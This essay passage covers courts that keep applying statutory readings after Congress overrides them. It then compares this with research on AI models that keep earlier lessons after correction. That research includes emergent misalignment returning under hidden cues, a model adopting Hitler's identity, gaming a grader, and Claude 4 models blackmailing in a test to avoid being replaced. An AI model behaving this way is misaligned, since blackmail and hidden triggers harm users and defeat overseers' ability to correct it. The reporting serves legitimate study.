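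The argument from compromise is harder to answer. Justice Antonin Scalia made a version of it in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), after the majority treated Congress's failure to amend Title VII as approval of an earlier decision. He objected that the provision was "part of a total legislative package containing many quids pro quo". An essay from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, explains that members who accepted a provision only as part of a bargain will not vote for it again once a court has secured the parts they liked.

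An override is also a compromise. Some senators may have agreed to overturn *Lorance* for seniority systems only because the bill left the other time limits alone. A judge who presumes that Congress rejected the whole decision may give one side something it failed to win in the negotiations.

Widiss acknowledges that courts might give an override broader effect than a majority of legislators would have approved. This is one reason she rejects a stricter rule under which every override would erase the old reading. She replies that judges would still be applying the statute's words, and that narrow words would still encourage narrow rulings. A court could also reaffirm the old reading if an interest group had pushed an override through for its own benefit.

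Scalia's argument counts at least as strongly against what courts do now. A judge who infers from a narrow override that Congress approved of the remaining reasoning is reading approval into silence, which is what Scalia objected to. The Federalist Society essay also cites a survey of congressional staff by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman, who found that drafters seldom use the interpretive rules that courts rely on most. That weakens the case for *expressio unius*, but it also means drafters probably don't have Widiss's presumption in mind when they write an override. If neither inference is safe, the judge has to interpret the words afresh, without a presumption either way. Widiss would then get most of what she wants for the amended statute, but nothing for related statutes.

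The Congressional Research Service lists as a common canon the presumption that Congress does not intend to change judge-made law. If "judge-made law" includes readings of statutes, Widiss's presumption would also require courts to reverse their usual assumption.

Other critics might say that the rule would change nothing, because a court that likes the old reading could analyze the statute afresh and reach the same result. Widiss expects this to happen sometimes, but thinks that having to give reasons would discourage it. *Gross* casts doubt on this, since Thomas gave plenty of reasons for his reading.

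She drew her examples from employment discrimination, and in 2009 she had only informal reports from colleagues that shadow precedents were common elsewhere. She accepted that businesses may need predictable law more than a fresh reading of it, but she opposed limiting the rules to employment. The definition of disability, for example, applies to shops and public services as well as employers, so under such a limit one override would have had two different effects.

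### Lower courts and the Supreme Court's authority

Letting lower courts disregard an overridden reading conflicts with their duty to follow the Supreme Court's precedents. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), the Court told appeals courts to follow a precedent that directly controls a case, even if later decisions have undermined its reasoning, and to leave overruling it to the Supreme Court. The practical case for this rule is strong, because if every trial judge could decide how much of a precedent an override had displaced, the same federal statute would mean different things in neighboring districts until a higher court settled the question.

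Under a more cautious rule, a lower court would apply the old reading but state its doubts, in the hope that the Supreme Court would take up the question. Widiss admits that this fits better with the ordinary rules of precedent. She objects that some questions never reach the Court, and that lower courts could decide others wrongly for years before those reach it. She also denies that her rule amounts to defiance. Lower courts have to interpret each override anyway, and under her proposal they would decide how a later statute affected a precedent, subject to appeal.

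She is less persuasive on the breastfeeding cases. Judges went on following *Gilbert* even after *Newport News*, and she concludes that they need to be sure they may disregard an overridden decision. But Simpson never cited *Newport News*, and Kaplan never mentioned the override. Judges who miss a Supreme Court ruling about a particular override may well miss a general rule about overrides too.

### What courts have accepted

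The Supreme Court reasoned much as Widiss recommends in *Newport News* and *CBOCS*, but announced no general rule in either case. It has moved away from her approach on related statutes. Widiss opposes the inference that Congress wants a different standard wherever it has not amended the text, but she acknowledged in 2021 that this inference is "now firmly established" in the Court's precedents. State courts can take a different approach to state law, as Iowa's supreme court did on disability.

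The Court also still draws conclusions from congressional silence. Aaron Baum argues that in cases about major policy questions, the Court has relied on rejected bills and congressional inaction to deny the executive branch powers it claimed.

Congress could adopt the presumptions by statute. Scholars disagree about whether Congress may tell courts how to interpret future laws, but *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) points out that many state legislatures have codified rules of interpretation. Agencies are a less promising route than they were in 2009. Courts then generally had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024.

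Judges can avoid the most obvious mistakes without any new rule. Widiss (2015), in *Practical Tips for Interpreting Statutory Overrides*, tells them to start with the current statute, compare any older decision with the amended text, and reexamine lower-court decisions that relied on the overridden one. They should also read the law as Congress passed it, because the findings that name a rejected decision may not appear in the published code. The best list of overrides is the appendix to Christiansen and Eskridge's study, but it ends in 2011 and covers only Supreme Court decisions. Widiss also tells lawyers that while the Court's signals remain mixed, they can argue for whichever view of an override helps their client. This is sound professional advice, but it will also keep the old decisions in use.

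Judges could also help citators flag overridden decisions sooner by stating in their opinions that an amendment supersedes a decision in whole or part. The citators' editors should then flag the decision, even if the judge holds that the old reading still governs the case at hand. *Communication Breakdown* also proposes that Westlaw and Lexis change their coding rules, and that the Congressional Research Service, Congress's drafting office or the agencies publish lists of overrides.

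### How to draft an override

Congress could prevent some shadow precedents by rejecting a court's reasoning as well as its result. Widiss recommends defining the disputed words, to show that words already in the statute have a new meaning, and making clear that any list of examples is not exhaustive. The statute itself should name the decision Congress is rejecting, because some judges ignore committee reports. If Congress means to restore the law, it should not describe the override as "expanding" it.

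If Congress agrees with part of a decision, it can enact that part. In 1991 it kept the requirement in *Wards Cove* that employees identify a particular practice, while overriding the rest. An override can also endorse an earlier precedent. Nourse's *Underwrites, Overrides, and Recovered Precedents* (2018) cites the *Patterson* override, whose text affirmed that section 1981 bans discrimination by private parties, as the Court had held in a 1976 case about private schools.

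The layout of a statute can also help. Texas bans employment discrimination based on age and disability in the same sentence as discrimination based on race and sex, and its legislature adopted the motivating-factor standard for the whole list. According to Widiss, federal trial courts have recognized that an older worker in Texas has a lighter burden under state law than under federal law. *Cross-Statute Employment Discrimination Claims and the Need for a Super Statute* (2022) similarly proposes a single national statute to replace several that have different causation standards and remedies.

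### Why drafting cannot solve the problem

Some scholars would have courts always read overrides narrowly and require Congress to spell out anything broader in text passed by both houses. Widiss grants that such a fixed rule would be predictable, but she doubts that any drafter could satisfy it.

Courts often give several reasons for a decision, and the reasons are not always consistent. If Congress rejects only the main one, a judge may infer that it accepted the others. If Congress answers them all, the statute becomes cluttered and members have more to fight over. Even a careful definition can fail, as the 1978 Act's did when Simpson left out the words "but are not limited to". Overriding part of a decision can also leave the status of earlier cases in doubt. After 1991, courts struggled over the precedents *Wards Cove* had relied on.

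Related statutes make the task nearly impossible. Courts use decisions about Title VII to interpret the laws on housing and education, so if Congress amended the age and disability statutes but not the housing law, it might seem to have left housing out on purpose. This has already happened on a smaller scale in Ohio, where the legislature had added the language of the federal pregnancy amendment to its employment law but not to its law on shops and other public accommodations. Widiss reports that in *Derungs v. Wal-Mart* (2004) a federal appeals court concluded from this omission that the public accommodations law did not cover discrimination over breastfeeding. Christiansen and Eskridge warn more generally that when Congress adds protections in one place, it "runs the risk of negating them elsewhere".

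They suggest amending the Dictionary Act, which supplies general definitions for federal statutes, to stop courts from drawing such inferences on a particular issue. Drafters would then not have to search the entire federal code. They also propose a faster procedure for overrides. If six justices certified a question to Congress and committees in both houses approved a bill, each house would vote on it without a filibuster. This might work well for technical problems that the justices agree Congress should fix. In a case like *Ledbetter* or *Gross*, however, the four dissenters would need two justices from the majority to join them.

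Congress can always override a court again, but that takes years. Brudney's *Congressional commentary on judicial interpretations of statutes* traces the word "subterfuge" in the age discrimination statute through a Supreme Court decision, an override in 1978, another decision, and another override in 1990.

Widiss's more basic objection to leaving everything to drafters is that if courts give effect only to the words an override adds, Congress has no way to say that the original words were right and the court misread them.

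### Negative legislation

The Federalist Society essay proposes "negative legislation", in which Congress would declare only that a named court's interpretation in a named case is incorrect. Later courts could not adopt that interpretation again but could choose any other reasonable one. This goes further than Widiss's presumption, under which a court may return to the old reading if it finds good enough reasons.

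The advantage is that members of Congress would not have to agree on a replacement. In the essay's example, a court holds that judges deciding whether to shorten a prisoner's sentence under the First Step Act of 2018 may consider the prisoner's rehabilitation but not later changes in the law. Forty percent of Congress agrees. The rest is split between members who would let judges consider both and members who would let them consider neither. Neither group can pass its own version, but together they can strike out the court's. The next court might then adopt a rule that nobody in Congress wanted, under which judges may consider changes in the law but not rehabilitation.

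A law of this kind would have worked well against *Gilbert*, because it would have removed the comparison between pregnant women and everyone else in cases about breastfeeding as well as pregnancy. But it would have been dangerous after *Price Waterhouse*. If Congress had only struck out O'Connor's test in 1991, the Supreme Court could have replaced it with the but-for test. Women suing under Title VII would then have had to prove that sex was the but-for cause of the employer's decision, as *Gross* requires older workers to prove for age.

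Under the Constitution, Congress may change the law but may not dictate the outcome of a particular case under existing law. In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld an environmental statute that cited two pending cases, because the statute had changed the rules that applied to them. The essay argues that negative legislation also makes new law, by narrowing the range of meanings a statute can have. The model wording makes this argument harder to defend, because declaring an interpretation "incorrect" sounds like a judgment on the old law. An instruction not to use the interpretation in future would more clearly change the law.

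Congress already has a similar power over agencies. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can reject a new regulation with a one-sentence resolution, and the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again without new authority from Congress. But according to the essay, none of the 286 overrides on Christiansen and Eskridge's list is negative legislation. One possible reason is that a majority large enough to reject a court's reading can usually agree on a better one, and would rather enact it than risk what the next judge decides. The essay expects members of Congress to like the idea because they could take credit if the next reading proved popular and blame the courts if it did not, though it concedes that the public may not benefit.

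## Experiments in which corrected AI models kept an earlier lesson

An override settles the cases its drafters had in mind but often leaves nearby ones in doubt, and researchers have found a similar pattern when they correct AI language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of how it should behave, or reward it for answers they prefer. If the model picks up a false belief or a bad habit, they usually correct it with further examples. This adjusts the weights again but does not delete the earlier lesson, and developers cannot look up which rule the model has learned from the new examples.

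Several rules can fit the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy went on to favor cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture, though no one could have predicted either result from the cheese chats alone.

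### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers had already seen the problem in much simpler systems. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still played skillfully, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Both rules had earned the same reward during training. This is misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but not its developers' intention, and carries that goal into new situations.

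Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels increased the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later pursued coins in any part of it.

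In a maze game, the agent, a mouse, had always found its cheese in the upper right corner. It kept using location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over a fairly large area.

The varied levels were part of these agents' training from the start, so none of them had to unlearn a goal. The 2 percent figure therefore shows how little variety can prevent a wrong lesson in one game, but not how much would correct an agent that had already learned to run right.

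### Insecure code and the cues that bring it back

Language models allow a more direct test. In 2025, a group led by Jan Betley fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have proposed several remedies. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those remedies removed the problem or only hid it.

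In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then corrected it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. They tested it on eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. After the full correction, the model gave almost no misaligned answers and matched the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the original coding tasks. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41 percent.

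That is only one answer in 250. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time under the same instruction, so the later chat training had removed nearly all of the problem in both settings. But a developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have concluded that none of it was left.

Much more survived when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training:

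| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1: 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | Zero | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |

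In the recipe experiment, the model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These misaligned answers were not about recipes. The fishing cue brought back the broad misbehavior, including kinds the model had never seen in training.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. The remedies mostly undo the general shift. This would also explain why more bad behavior remained after mixing than after later correction. In a mixture, the bad examples are present throughout training, and a model can fit all of the data by behaving badly in one context and well in the rest.

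A third remedy, inoculation prompting, is meant to use this tendency. Developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that requests or excuses the bad behavior, hoping the model will link the two and behave well without the instruction. The researchers tried it on data that had led GPT-4.1 to adopt Adolf Hitler's identity when a question came in a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. After inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it did so nearly every time the instruction was present and almost never otherwise. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led the model to identify as Hitler at substantial rates, although the results varied widely between training runs. With a differently worded inoculation, only close variants of the wording had this effect.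 Developers testing for leftover behavior may therefore have trouble guessing which cues to try.

Two changes to the training reduced the misalignment that remained. Both experiments used models that had learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions on purpose. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself, 11.6 percent of its answers to the open questions were misaligned under the original instruction, compared with 21.6 percent when another model wrote them. Training on self-written answers did not help one of the other models. Including written reasoning in the examples lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. The reasoning probably helped because it gave a harmless explanation for each wrong answer, namely that the user had asked for one.

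### Clean examples that strengthen a hidden condition

Good examples can strengthen a bad lesson. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a small model learned almost nothing from bad examples until the researchers added good ones.

In one of their experiments, the bad examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion used to grade its work, under an instruction that excused this. After the small model Qwen3-8B was trained only on these examples, 6.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. When the researchers replaced four-fifths of the bad examples with the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, given under a normal instruction, the rate under the excusing instruction rose to 15.7 percent. Under the normal instruction, it stayed at 4.5 percent.

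A harmless version shows the effect more clearly. A model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A second copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered anyone in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

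Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the bad examples the task and the cue always appear together, so either could account for the trait. Training favors the task, because it is a much larger part of each example than a name is. Ordinary conversation does not involve continuing lists of numbers, so the trait never shows. Clean examples of the same task rule out that explanation and leave only the cue. The share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the cue is

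share = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of bad examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the original model's resistance to change, expressed as a additional examples of the task alone and c of the cue alone, none showing the trait. With a at 50, c at 1,500 and 5,000 bad examples, the share is 3 percent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 percent, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3 percent. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 72 percent is not evidence for the formula. Its general shape does fit their results. For example, replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the German down to zero.

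The clean and bad data in these experiments were part of the same training. Nobody has shown that a later correction with contrasting examples would have this effect, and in the insecure-code experiments a later correction reduced the problem in both settings. But the formula suggests that a correction could go wrong by teaching a model where a behavior is unwanted and so helping it learn where the behavior belongs.

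### Why some lessons spread and others stay put

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict how widely a new behavior will spread. They trained copies of two small models, teaching each copy one of four habits (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users or cheating on coding tasks) under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. They then tested each of the resulting 120 models under the other prompts.

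A habit a model learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while some habits learned under unusual prompts hardly spread. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with no special prompt. The bigger the change, the more narrowly the habit later spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. They think a default character influences the model's behavior under every prompt, so training that alters this character changes behavior under all of them.

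If so, developers should give corrections under the model's ordinary settings and should not expect a special instruction to undo a general lesson. To test the second point, the researchers used no system prompt while fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. An instruction to refuse such requests lowered the acceptance rate to 26 percent, whereas the original model had accepted none.

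Earlier training also affects how later lessons spread. When the researchers first taught a model about goblins under its default settings and then again under another prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others fell from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. How far a correction under one prompt spreads to others may therefore depend on the model's earlier training.

Commercial models also tie behaviors to incidental features of a question. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could add correctly, but something in the wording triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Such habits usually survived small changes in phrasing. In Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, the researchers traced similar failures to accidental patterns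 in the data, such as a broad idea represented by only a narrow set of examples. Their tool searches for failures, so it cannot show how common they are in normal use.

### From chat to tools

Developers worry most about agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as email to carry out a task by itself. In a well-known test, the model acts as a company's email agent. It reads messages showing that the company is about to replace it, and it could prevent this by unethical means such as blackmail.

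Claude 4 models sometimes took that chance. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain that nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not carry over to tool use. They think that the models, lacking guidance, fell back on what their first round of training had taught them from fiction, in which AI characters often behave badly. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

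Researchers first tried to correct Sonnet 4 by training it on about 10,000 scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Although these scenarios closely resembled the tests, misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

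A low score on the test did not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Training experimental models on near-copies of the test did not reduce their misbehavior in a broader automated audit. Anthropic had also used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two Claude models differ in other ways too, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

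The correction that generalized best consisted of chats that least resembled the test. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, with no tools and no threat to the assistant. This correction matched the best result from the near-copies of the test with about 1/28 as much data, and did better in the audit.

Other groups have had similar success with chat alone. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.6-27B write its own dilemmas from a document of principles, in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether the assistant had permission to act. After the model was trained on single-turn answers to these dilemmas, its rate of misbehavior in the email test fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent. Li and colleagues trained two older Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles before showing them examples of good behavior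 in chats. The models' rates of misbehavior fell from 68 to 5 percent and from 54 to 7 percent. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced the rates nearly as much.

These results show that a correction made in chat can extend to other settings. They are less conclusive about how far it extends, because all three groups relied heavily on the same family of scenarios. Qwen 3.6 is also recent enough that its training data may have included descriptions of the test, whereas the models Kutasov and colleagues used predate the test's publication. On a different test, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests with tools, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average score only from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100.

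Safety may be harder to transfer than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes experiments with a simulated drone, a language model doing customer-relations work and a simple control problem. In each, the learner imitated either a teacher that avoided risks or one that ignored them. It copied both about equally well on the training tasks, but had much more trouble applying the careful teacher's behavior to new tasks. How to be careful depends on the task in complicated ways, so more training on a few tasks may not be enough.

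Keeping an earlier lesson can also be beneficial. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents to act safely and then trained them only to be helpful. The agents kept 84 percent of the gain in safety, although the researchers had expected the second round of training to undo the first.

### Edited facts

Corrections to facts can be tested more exactly than corrections to behavior, because what else must change follows logically. If a model learns that the footballer Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, it should also change its answer about the country he lives in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a large set of such questions to test three methods that edit a fact by changing a model's weights directly. They counted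 only edits that had worked, and only related questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy on the related questions was between 38 and 66 percent. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

The researchers examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models after edits by one of the methods, and only 20 to 27 percent repeated the old answer. In the rest, the model declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. Most of the failures therefore look more like damage to the model's knowledge than retention of an earlier lesson.

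Those models are now very old, but newer ones have a related weakness. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models on changed facts, for instance that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models stated the new fact correctly at least 97 percent of the time. But they were right only about 30 percent of the time when asked to name the head of state of that person's country without writing out intermediate steps. They answered such questions correctly 51 to 54 percent of the time when the questions relied on facts they had originally learned.

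Shi traced the difference to the order in which a model processes a question. The model has to identify the country in its middle layers before it can find the head of state. Fine-tuning had changed the word the model produced, but not the representation of the country used in the second step. In one model, this representation was still closer to the old country than to the new one for 62 percent of the questions. When Shi replaced it with the model's normal representation of the new country, accuracy on one form of the questions roughly doubled, to about 54 percent. A training method based on this finding raised accuracy on the full set to between 62 and 71 percent, higher than the models achieved with their original facts.

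This is good evidence that an old fact can still influence a model that outputs the new one. But in 25 to 56 percent of the wrong answers, the model gave the new fact itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state, rather than the old country's head of state. The model also did each step well separately, so writing out its reasoning would probably prevent many of these mistakes.

Some methods implant a fact more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a large model false beliefs, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Editing the weights directly did poorly throughout. Stating the claim in the prompt affected the model's answers, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. The third method fine-tuned the model on 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages,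 written as if the claim were true.

After that training, the model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually defended such beliefs through four rounds of argument with another model, and it kept most of them even when the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. Much of the success came from the variety of the documents, since training on paraphrases of a single text spread the belief less well.

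The method was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned from such documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

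## How far the comparison between courts and AI models holds

The resemblance between courts that keep applying an overridden reading and AI models that retain what they learned earlier is an analogy rather than a research finding. Its value depends on how closely the two cases match and whether they share any causes.

### Earlier comparisons between law and AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the reward used to train an AI system to a contract that does not cover every situation. Piano movers know not to break the banister even if their contract does not mention it, because law and custom supply what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI that could connect its stated reward to law and custom, as people do with contracts.

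*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, by He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), compares three steps in training a model on written principles to legislation, adjudication and enforcement: developers write the principles, a model judges which answers comply with them, and those judgments are used to train the final model. The researchers asked five models whether real conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. Telling every model to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced the disagreement, and so did rewriting the principles.

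Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a wider range of approaches. Developers might train AI to obey the law, to interpret its instructions as judges interpret statutes, or to serve its users as a trustee serves a beneficiary. Kolt and colleagues argue that one advantage of law is that legislatures and courts keep updating it, so a model designed to follow it would have an up-to-date target.

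Courts sometimes publish opinions that apply the old law after an override, which complicates that argument. Developers train models on large collections of court opinions, so a model could learn an overridden reading from them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that getting models to absorb frequent changes in the law is a technical challenge.

These works are mainly about how to write, interpret and follow rules. Shadow precedents also raise the question of what remains of an old interpretation after someone has corrected it.

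### Matching the parts

| In court | In a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The statute | The objective the developers intended | Anyone can read a statute, but training examples convey an objective only in part |
| The first decision, such as *Gilbert* | The first rule the model learned | A court publishes its rule, but researchers have to infer a model's |
| The override | The correction | Congress changes the text, but developers change the model |
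| A neighboring provision, or facts the override does not name | A situation the correction did not cover | A neighboring provision may have a purpose of its own |

A court's first decision also has an authority that a model's first learned rule lacks. *Gilbert* was the law until Congress changed it, and employers could rely on it, whereas the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right was a mistake from the start. A judge who keeps an old reading can cite the usual reasons for following precedent, which Widiss lists as fairness, predictability and efficiency, although she thinks shadow precedents often undermine all three. Nobody has even a weak reason of this kind to want a model to keep a mistaken rule.

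An override adds words to the law and leaves the same judges to read them, while further training changes the model itself. An instruction placed before the user's question is closer to an override, because it adds text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, such an instruction only partly restored refusals in a model that had learned to accept harmful requests.

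*Martinez*, a breastfeeding case, is a closer parallel to a corrected model than *Gross*, an age discrimination case. In a breastfeeding case, a court applies the same statute to new facts, much as a model uses the same weights in a new situation. An age claim falls under a separate statute, and Congress may have wanted a different rule there.

### Corrections narrower than the error

The most plausible common cause is that the correction is narrower than the error. The 1978 Act named pregnancy and the override of *Lorance* named seniority systems, but the reasoning in both overridden decisions applied more widely. Narrow drafting cannot be the whole explanation, because some courts kept the old definition of disability even after Congress rejected it in broad terms.

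The experiments also support this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training a model directly on the blackmail tests was likely to fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem. Editing facts in a model has a similar limit. *SUIT* (2025) compared three methods of editing a model's weights, using 100 edits about well-known subjects. With the two better methods, the model always gave the new fact when a question used another name for the subject, but it answered only 21 to 26 percent of questions correctly when the answer followed logically from the edit. All three methods scored zero on one type of question that combined the edit with another fact, which may be due to the questions as much as the methods.

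These failures show that a correction can be too narrow, but they do not show that the model returns to the old fact where the correction does not apply. Cohen and colleagues examined similar failures in older models and found that most of the wrong answers did not repeat the old fact.

A narrow correction is also harder to recognize in training data than in a statute. A lawyer can make a reasonable guess about an override's reach from its wording, but developers cannot judge a correction's reach from the situations their examples depict. The correction that generalized best for Kutasov and colleagues was the one that least resembled the failed test.

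### Naming one case and excluding others

Judges often infer that Congress meant to leave out other cases when it named only one. The legal evidence for this cause is the most direct, because judges state the inference in their opinions, as Thomas did in *Gross* and Kennedy did in *Nassar*. The problem can arise even when Congress agrees with a court. According to *Communication Breakdown*, if Congress writes a court's reading into one statute but not into similar ones, later courts have to decide whether the omission matters.

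There is little evidence that models make this inference. He and colleagues tested 12 methods of interpretation, including one called "omitted case", which treats whatever a rule does not mention as outside it. When the models were not told how to interpret a rule, their judgments were least like those produced by restrictive methods such as this one and most like those produced by broad ones. The study tested how models read written rules and did not examine what they learn from corrective training.

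The closest experimental parallel is the model that Clarke and colleagues trained to answer only Michael in German. That model learned the limit from contrasting examples for other users, whereas a judge who applies *expressio unius* has no such examples and infers the limit from Congress's silence.

A model might still learn to confine a correction in a similar way. Suppose developers add examples of honest answers about medicine to training data that still contains flattering answers about users' poetry. The model could learn to be honest about medicine but keep flattering users about their poetry. It would learn that limit from the contrast between the two kinds of examples, rather than from the fact that the correction was about medicine. The experiments with Michael did not test later corrections, so this remains a conjecture.

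### Later decisions and later models

Courts also preserve an old rule by building on it, as trial judges did when they followed *Macfarlan* in later disability cases. In *Patterson*, which Congress later overrode, the Supreme Court said it can reconsider its own precedents when Congress has "removed or weakened the conceptual underpinnings" of a decision, but a trial judge has less freedom to discard a higher court's decision.

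OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit spread through successive models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT then offered. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many answers mentioning these creatures in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

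OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress goblin mentions in its coding tool.

As in *Macfarlan*, a rule passed into later material whose origin was hard to see. But GPT-5.5 learned the habit from data that nobody had yet corrected, so the episode shows how a habit spreads but doesn't show that it persists after a correction.

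A correction can also leave an older, underlying lesson in place. *Lorance* relied on *Evans* and *Ricks*, and both remained good law after Congress overrode *Lorance*. To test whether Claude 4's misbehavior came from earlier training on fiction, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the improvement from such documents lasted through later training with rewards. This is better evidence of cause than most of the legal cases provide, because the researchers could change the underlying lesson and measure the result.

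### Two authorities and published reasons

A trial judge must obey both Congress and the Supreme Court, but a model has no comparable duty to follow its earlier training. Some developers rank the instructions a model receives, as OpenAI does in its "chain of command." This ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between a correction and the earlier training it was meant to replace.

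Judges may also disagree with Congress about policy. Widiss notes that courts in Barnes's sample almost always agreed with one another after tax overrides but never after civil rights overrides. Politics probably explains part of that difference, but it cannot explain the behavior of an AI agent that runs past a coin.

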